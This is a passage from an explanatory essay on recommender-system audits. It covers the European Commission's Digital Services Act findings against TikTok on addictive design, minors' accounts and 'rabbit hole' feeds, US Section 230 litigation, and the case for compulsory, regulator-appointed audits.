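TikTok's 2025 risk assessment is much less specific. According to Isola, the company gave one severity rating, "Medium-High", and one probability rating, "Likely", to a category that included repeated exposure to similar videos, long periods of use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. Readers therefore can't tell how likely TikTok thought repeated exposure was on its own. Isola adds that TikTok measured its user controls by how many people used them, not by whether they changed what those people saw.

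The DSA leaves audit methods largely to voluntary standards. In a 2023 Verfassungsblog article, legal commentators called for a standard on recommender systems, along with scrutiny by civil society and independent experts. A standard would also make it possible to compare platforms, which is difficult if each has its own benchmarks.

### The Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. In preliminary findings two years later, it objected to features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It thought TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok called these findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker,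 *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

On 24 July 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's treatment of minors' accounts breached the Digital Services Act (*Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026). Minors could make their accounts public, and the For You feed could recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. The Commission wanted TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos to other users and to make those videos visible by default only to people the minor had accepted.

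The European Commission issued its preliminary finding on rabbit holes on 6 November 2026. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest".

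The Commission says that TikTok did not adequately assess how its algorithm may lead people into rabbit holes, and that it did not take effective measures against them. Neither part of this finding requires proof that the feed made a particular teenager ill. In the argument about rabbit holes, the weakest evidence is for the claim that repeated exposure makes people worse. A family suing for damages would usually have to prove that claim, whereas under the DSA TikTok can be in breach for failing to investigate it properly.

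*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that the investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos and the "SkinnyTok" trend. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from mental-health professionals and system-design specialists, and obtained internal documents and data from TikTok. One official told reporters that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

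That is plausible, since test accounts can show whether a feed repeats a theme the account has watched. But the Commission keeps its test methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them, so the public can't judge how typical the 20,000 videos were. TikTok has the right to examine and challenge the evidence.

The Commission found that TikTok's "dispersion" models, which are supposed to vary the feed, did not reduce repetition enough. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The Commission said the button is weak because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of a user's request to see less of something.

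Suppose, for example, that a recommender adds one point to a theme's score each time someone watches a video on it to the end, and subtracts five when they press "not interested". If someone presses the button and then finishes five more videos on the theme, the score returns to what it was before they pressed it. People who find it hard to look away from upsetting videos would lose the benefit of the button fastest.

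The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would be a major change, because the audit by Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos influenced TikTok's recommendations more than following accounts did. The change would help people who linger on videos they would rather not see, but it would do less for a teenager who likes every weight-loss video or asks for more, unless TikTok also limited repetition.

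TikTok said the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate and distort our platform's architecture", according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). It also said it gives users direct control over what they see. TikTok can now reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, before deciding whether TikTok broke the law.

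If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. X's fine was a little over 1% of that maximum. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*, reports that the Commission would rather fix the problem than punish TikTok, and that DSA proceedings have no fixed deadlines.

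This was the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok. The campaign group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie complains in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that none has yet had far-reaching consequences for the company, though one led to a settlement in December 2025, when TikTok made binding commitments on advertising transparency. The Commission is also investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram. In September 2026 it proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying only on engagement to recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired that provision.

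### Lawsuits in the United States

Americans have learned about ranking mainly through lawsuits and leaks. A major obstacle for people who sue is Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Appeals courts disagree about whether it also protects recommendations.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to the girl. The Third Circuit held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not block the claim. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the killer. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 blocked her claim, because arranging and distributing other people's posts is part of what a publisher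 does. Neither court decided whether the recommendations had caused the deaths.

Lawsuits can reveal facts that companies would not otherwise publish. The antitrust case against Meta showed how little time people spend on friends' posts. In New York's case, TikTok confirmed that some users keep an older version of the app during safety tests. But plaintiffs look for evidence about the harm they are suing over, often years after it happened, and a settlement can end a case before the public sees that evidence. TikTok recently settled with Alabama, and the European officials said the agreement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case.

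The 2022 housing settlement with Meta is closer to a required audit because it set numerical targets and put the company under court oversight. It covered only housing ads.

### Should audits be compulsory?

The strongest reason to require audits by law is that the platform has the records an auditor needs. Outsiders have to work without those records, and a company can make their work more difficult, as X did by banning scraping. A legal requirement also means that someone examines the system before a child's death or a leaked document prompts an investigation.

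Some companies may respond to such a duty by doing less research, because a study that finds harm can become evidence against them. Lawsuits create the same incentive. The DSA counters this incentive by making an inadequate risk assessment itself a breach, as the first part of the TikTok finding illustrates. This works only if the regulator can tell a serious assessment from a superficial one. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that the effect of the transparency rules depends on the bodies that oversee them.

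The US government has criticised Europe's enforcement against technology companies as censorship, and the dispute has led to threats of tariffs, according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*. European officials reply that the TikTok case isn't about removing content. But if TikTok shows fewer weight-loss videos because a regulator objected to the feed, fewer people will see some lawful videos. This is a real drawback of Article 35, which requires platforms to reduce risks. It is a much weaker objection to Articles 34 and 37, which require them to measure risks and have someone check the work.

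Data access can also threaten users' privacy, since a viewing history can reveal depression or an eating disorder. The DSA therefore requires data sharing to comply with EU privacy law and take account of trade secrets and security. An auditor can reduce this risk by running tests on the platform's own computers and taking away only the totals.

While companies choose their auditors and supply the benchmarks, the argument that they will buy favourable audits is harder to answer. Under the DSA, very large platforms already pay a yearly fee for the Commission's supervision, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income, but they don't choose who supervises them. Lawmakers could fund audits the same way and let the regulator appoint the auditor and approve the tests.
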